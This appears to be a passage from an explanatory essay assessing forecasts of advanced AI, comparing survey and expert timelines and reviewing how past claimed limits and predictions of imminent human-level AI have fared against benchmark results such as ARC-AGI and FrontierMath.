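| Forecaster | Event | Date | When asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI could build its own successor without people | 60% by end of 2028 | May 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | A company would sooner give up its human programmers than its AI ones | Median mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI, including robotics | October 2032 | July 2026 |
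| FRI experts | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in all mainly non-physical jobs | Median 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | October 2023 |
| AI Impacts | Machines can fully take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 | October 2023 |

The two AI Impacts forecasts show how much a question's wording affects the answers. The 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task better and more cheaply than people. These answers are inconsistent, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Some researchers may have imagined more obstacles when they thought about whole jobs. But with answers this inconsistent, a survey date alone is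 weak evidence about when anything will happen.

Clark and the FRI panel could both be right. An AI that builds its own successor could still be worse than a good lawyer or therapist. How long AI would then take to match them depends on how fast self-improvement goes and how well it carries over to other work. Estimates of the speed vary widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interviews in which AI researchers expected automating research to make progress 2 to 20 times faster. Twenty years of progress at the ordinary pace would take ten years at the low end of that range and one year at the high end.

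The forecast dates also depend on conditions. FRI's median date of 2050 assumes that the event happens before 2100. The median probability of that is 80%, so the two medians together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the median date without the condition would be later. Pachocki's forecast assumes that development "continues along its current path", but he and Amodei both hope to slow it down. If they succeed, their early dates could turn out wrong even if no technical limit caused the delay.

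Some forecasts also go out of date within months. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by AI Impacts, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier. In December 2025, Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. By the following November, he thought that AI matching the best AI researchers was very near. Not everyone updates this quickly, and FRI says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

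### How claimed limits have fared

In January 2022 LeCun gave an example of something he said a language model could never learn from text: if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He said no text explains this because it is too obvious, so even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't know it. Models trained mostly on text were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

LeCun also argued that small error rates must compound in generated text. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal error, a 10,000-token solution would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. But models now regularly solve hard problems with reasoning of that length, partly because they notice and correct many of their mistakes.

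Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Progress did not stall, but Marcus may have been right about the need for symbols, because current agents rely heavily on running programs and, in mathematics, on proof checkers.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 FRI tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, has admitted that AI keeps exceeding his expectations, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

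The ARC-AGI benchmarks directly test a claimed limit, because François Chollet designed the first one in 2019 to measure what he thought deep learning lacked. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are of little use. A version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the first benchmark in December 2024. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from about 3% to 95% in about 16 months.

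ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored 0.5% at launch. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare companies' models, and 99.9% with software that includes OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's input.

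The 37-point difference does not come from the model's weights. Astra could evidently infer the rules of nearly all the games, but often needed help keeping track of what it had found. This supports the view that notes can replace weight updates while an agent stays in one environment. The result leaves open whether an agent that has played a hundred games would learn the next one faster, which would be closer to learning on the job. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models and does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent.

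Scores fell to nearly zero each time the format changed. The designers deliberately choose tasks that current models fail, so each new version starts with low scores even if models are improving at everything. The drops are therefore weak evidence that models learn the format of a benchmark and generalise poorly to the next one. The time scores take to recover is more informative, and it has shrunk from years to months.

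FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. By then, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. These changes explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the old Tier 4 problems were faulty and every correct answer came from the sound ones, the early score on sound problems would have been only about 9%. A more serious caveat is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems.

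Results outside benchmarks make it hard to attribute all of this to familiarity with the tests. 80,000 Hours mentions that AI helped settle a mathematical question that had been open for 87 years, so its training data could not have included the answer.

These results refute the claim that current methods cannot infer new rules from a few examples or do research-level mathematics. They don't refute the claim that AI lacks research judgement, since both benchmarks supply the problem and a way to recognise the answer. The agents whose papers were rejected by their judges were given neither. The results also don't show that models can keep learning for months, and the companies that predicted a satisfying solution to that problem in 2026 have not yet shown one publicly.

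Our memory of such claims is also biased. A single success refutes a claim that AI will never do something, and that success makes news, while a limit that persists for another year gets much less attention.

### How predictions of imminence have fared

Predictions that powerful AI is close have a poor long-term record. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The same year, Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before 2000. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third were for a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

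Vinge's forecast has lasted longer than most. In 1993 he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The 30 years ended in 2023 without a system that most people would call generally superhuman. The wider window runs to the end of 2030, and Clark's and Kokotajlo's dates fall inside it.

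Near-term predictions have often been wrong about jobs even when they were roughly right about the technology. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Programs did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still train and employ radiologists, whose work also includes unusual cases and conversations with other doctors. Predictions about AI researchers' jobs could be wrong in the same way if the tasks AI does well are a smaller part of the work than they appear.

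The companies' recent forecasts have a mixed record. In March 2025 Amodei said AI might be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Even at Anthropic, Claude wrote only just over 80% of merged code in May 2026, though its share later passed 90%. His prediction was about a year too early for his own company and more for the industry. Elon Musk said in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025. He now expects xAI's models to improve without people by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times.

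Sam Altman made a more modest claim, which has held up better. In June 2025 he wrote that "the takeoff has started". According to TodayHeadline's *AI that can modify and improve its own code is here*, he meant that AI was helping researchers, not that it was rewriting itself. He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026, and that year's mathematical results support this forecast. His forecast of robots that do real-world tasks in 2027 is still open.

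Some careful forecasters seem to have recently underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR's estimate of a doubling is also several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers dismissed as extreme in 2025. But METR's range extends down to 1.3, so Greenblatt may not have been far off.

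Amodei told Patel in an interview that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That error would be small for a forecast covering decades, but most of the dates that the laboratories now give are only one or two years away. An error of the same size could double the wait or mean that the event is about to happen.
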